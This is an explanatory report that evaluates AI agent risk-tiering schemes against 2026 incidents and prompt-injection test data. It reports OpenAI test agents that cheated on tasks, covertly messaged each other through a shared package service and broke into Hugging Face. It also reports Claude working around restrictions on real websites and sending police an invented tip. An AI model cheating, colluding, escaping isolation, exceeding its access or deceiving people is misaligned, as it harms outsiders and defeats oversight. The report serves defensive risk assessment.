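In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with tools such as a command line, Python and a way to install software packages. The agents' connection to the outside was supposed to be restricted, and they weren't supposed to communicate with one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

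METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had improvised. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

The harm was real but could have been worse. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained full control of at least one server, saw live credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

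They did this to pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how that check worked. OpenAI's version of the software had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

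On paper, these agents would have been in tier 1. They were supposed to have no private data, and using a command line in a disposable sandbox doesn't involve spending, sending or disclosing anything on anyone's authority. They would also have scored low on CBRA, where 3 for autonomy and 1 for everything else gives 3 out of 81. Yet they did more damage to an outside organisation than the systems in the other three incidents.

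Part of this mistake was avoidable. Every sandbox could reach the same service for installing packages, OpenAI had given many of them the same credential for it, and the service was connected to the internet. METR found that the agents could leave each other messages using only the ordinary permissions for installing packages. A reviewer who had listed everything the sandboxes could write to, whatever its purpose, would have found a channel between agents that were supposed to be isolated.

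The rest was much harder to foresee, because the agents found software flaws that the software's own makers didn't know about, which no inventory can list. A model this capable may be able to reach more than it has been given access to. NIST, NSA and CISA now advise companies to design their security expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

Grading the agents one at a time would also have missed the danger. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, and most never used the message board. But of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. ARC's rule for groups would have missed the danger too, because under that rule a thousand low-risk agents still count as a low-risk group.

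It is unclear how much of this applies to a retailer's refund agent. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it ran without the safeguards that protect customers. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have caught the behaviour, but it expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. The refund agent, C, has no impossible tasks to cheat on, but its job is to close claims. That gives it some incentive to cheat, so the situation to test is a claim it can't settle by the normal route.

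The incident also shows the limits of monitoring, which counts towards OWASP's maturity levels. A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The intrusion into Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to the agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A retailer with one security engineer can't assume it would react faster.

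METR's figures are approximate. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential material, though METR took no payment beyond free use of the company's models. OpenAI's technical report confirms the main events, including the break-in, so the uncertainty is about the counts and the agents' reasoning.

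### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour. In some cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or bypassed limits on its tool for opening web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

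Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these incidents minimal. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department an invented tip about a homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched the description. Such a tip could waste an investigator's day or direct suspicion at an innocent person, so the potential harm was greater than the impact Anthropic describes. The company then cut off web access in its internal tests, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

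A reviewer would probably have described such a system as one that reads public web pages and, because it had no private data or sensitive tools, put it in tier 1 with the retailer's research agent that compares rivals' prices. But a browser that can fill in forms can also be used to send messages, place orders and make accusations. Had the reviewer noticed this, the system would have been in tier 3. The retailer should check whether its research agent can only fetch pages or can also submit forms, because both kinds of tool are called web access.

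Owners can also be wrong about whether a system has web access at all. In four earlier incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A tier based on the test's design would have been wrong from the start.

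In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. This rate comes from a hacking exercise and shouldn't be applied to a shopping agent, but the result does show that a review should treat open internet access as a separate item.

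### What each scheme would have flagged

The table shows how a reviewer might have graded the four systems from their descriptions. The last column gives the harm that investigators or the companies reported.

| System | Three-tier rule | Rule of Two | AWS scope | ARC | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 2 | Fails | 1 | High, if it reads regulated data | None known |
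| Replit's agent | 3 | Passes | 3 | High | Live records lost, then restored |
| OpenAI's test agents | 1 on paper | Passes on paper | 3 | High | Intrusion into another company |
| Claude with web access | 1, or 3 if it can submit forms | Passes | 1 or 3 | High, if it works alone | Minimal |

The Rule of Two flags only Copilot, the only one of the four where the danger came from an attacker. This is a fair result because Meta designed the rule for prompt injection, but a company that relied on it alone would have approved the other three.

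ARC rates all four high, but its rubric also rates System A high, so these ratings are weak evidence that ARC can pick out dangerous systems.

The three-tier rule classifies Replit's agent correctly but badly misclassifies OpenAI's. If it counted the ability to run code as a sensitive tool unless someone had tested the isolation around it, OpenAI's agents would have started in tier 3. This small change would also put many harmless data-analysis tools in tier 3 until someone had tested their sandboxes, and human testers might still have missed flaws that the agents later found. The change still seems worthwhile for agents built on the most capable models.

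### The same model in different settings

Incidents show what can go wrong but not how often. The best evidence on frequency comes from tests that attack the same model in several settings. Anthropic includes such tests in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It uses adaptive attackers, who change their approach when an attempt fails, and reports results separately for coding, computer use (where the model clicks and types on a screen) and browser use.

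VentureBeat summarises the results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and Digital Applied (2026) gives later ones for coding.

| Model | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
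| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

The same model went from no failures to failing most of the time when the setting changed. Both settings would normally be in tier 3, because a coding agent and an agent that operates a computer can both change things. If anything, the coding agent has more powerful tools. The tier is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attack succeeds, since it describes what an attacker would gain.

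After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, lower than it would be if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance. In that case, an attacker would have about an 86% chance of success within ten tries and near certainty long before 200. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others. An attacker who fails several times in the same scenario is therefore less likely to succeed on the next try than the average suggests, while one who finds a weak spot can use it repeatedly.

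The test may have been small, because the two figures for 200 attempts match 11 and 8 successes out of 14 scenarios. If there were only 14 scenarios, the safeguards prevented three successes, and their true benefit could be much larger or smaller.

Readers also can't compare the coding results across cards. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% and the newer Opus 4.8 had 2.09%, but the increase more likely reflects a harder test than a weaker model. NIST found the same effect in its agent hijacking tests of January 2025, when new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The models NIST tested are long out of date, but low rates still call for caution because they depend on the attacks used as well as the model.

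Models have improved since February. Anthropic reports that in June, Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. It also reports that the largest agent safety gains in Claude Opus 5, from July, were in resisting prompt injection across coding, computer use and browser use. The gap between settings will probably last longer than any of the rates, because a screen full of other people's text gives an attacker more places to put instructions.

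Suppose the retailer could let C issue refunds either through a narrow software interface that accepts an order number and an amount, or by operating the payment website on a screen. C would have the same authority and tier either way, but on the screen it would also read whatever else the page displayed, including customers' notes. The Opus 4.6 results suggest choosing the narrow interface, though they come from one model and the two settings tested differed in more than the display.

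A plain chatbot would presumably do best, since only the user can attack it and an attacker would gain little. But many products that look like plain chatbots no longer are. Willison (2026) points out that ordinary Claude chat remembers past conversations and can open web pages, which gives it access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. The three-tier rule puts it in at least tier 2, but a reviewer who judged it by its chat window would have put it in tier 1.

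### Would two assessors agree?

Tiers are useful only if different assessors would give the same system the same tier. The worked examples give reason to doubt that they would. Under both CBRA and ARC, example C's grade can change with how the assessor reads the framework, and OpenAI's agents could be in tier 1 or tier 3 depending on how the assessor classifies a command line.

One reader can find these differences in the wording, but that doesn't show how often real assessors disagree. To measure that, a company would have several assessors independently rate systems from the same written descriptions, then compare their tiers. It would also have to account for agreement by chance. If two assessors each assigned tiers at random, rating 70% of systems high, 20% medium and 10% low, they would still agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01).

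Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two assessors agreed on 70% of systems, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.54) ÷ 0.46, or about 0.35, which is roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Raw agreement can therefore be high under a scheme that puts nearly everything in one tier, even though the tiers give users very little information.

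The retailer could try this by having two employees separately grade the same ten systems and compare their answers. Ten systems are too few for a reliable kappa, but the disagreements would show which terms need a definition, most likely "sensitive tool" and "private data". A disagreement between tiers 1 and 3 is more serious than one between neighbouring tiers, but ordinary kappa counts both the same.

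### Do tiers predict losses?

The four incidents can't show whether harm follows the tiers, because a list of famous cases leaves out the systems in the same tiers that ran without trouble. Of the four, the agents with the lowest grade on paper did the most harm to outsiders, but one case shows only that a tier can fail to predict harm.

A proper test needs the number of systems in each tier as well as the number of incidents. Suppose an industry runs 10,000 connected assistants and 2,000 agents, and reports 40 incidents a year from the assistants and 60 from the agents. The agents have only 1.5 times as many incidents, but their yearly rate is 3%, compared with 0.4% for the assistants, which makes it more than seven times as high. A collection of incidents alone, such as OWASP's, can't provide these rates.

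Even complete counts would be hard to interpret, because tiers change what companies do. If a retailer puts C in tier 3, limits its payments and checks its refunds, C may lose less money than a neglected assistant in tier 2. The tier would then seem to be a poor predictor of losses, when in fact the controls it prompted had reduced them. A researcher would have to compare systems with similar controls, or follow companies that had assigned tiers to their systems but hadn't yet acted on them.

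Companies also miss their own incidents. Anthropic first looked for unauthorised access in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. A set of transcripts it had overlooked contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely with Claude, and reported finding nothing else as serious. A small retailer that keeps few logs would find far less, so a company may have more recorded incidents only because it looks for them.

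Serious losses are rare enough that one company could wait years to learn anything from them. Near-misses are more common, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise setting criteria for them in advance. For C, the retailer could count each time a clerk stops a duplicate refund or the payment system rejects a request above the limit. Twenty of these in a month would be a good reason to reduce C's permissions before the retailer lost any money.
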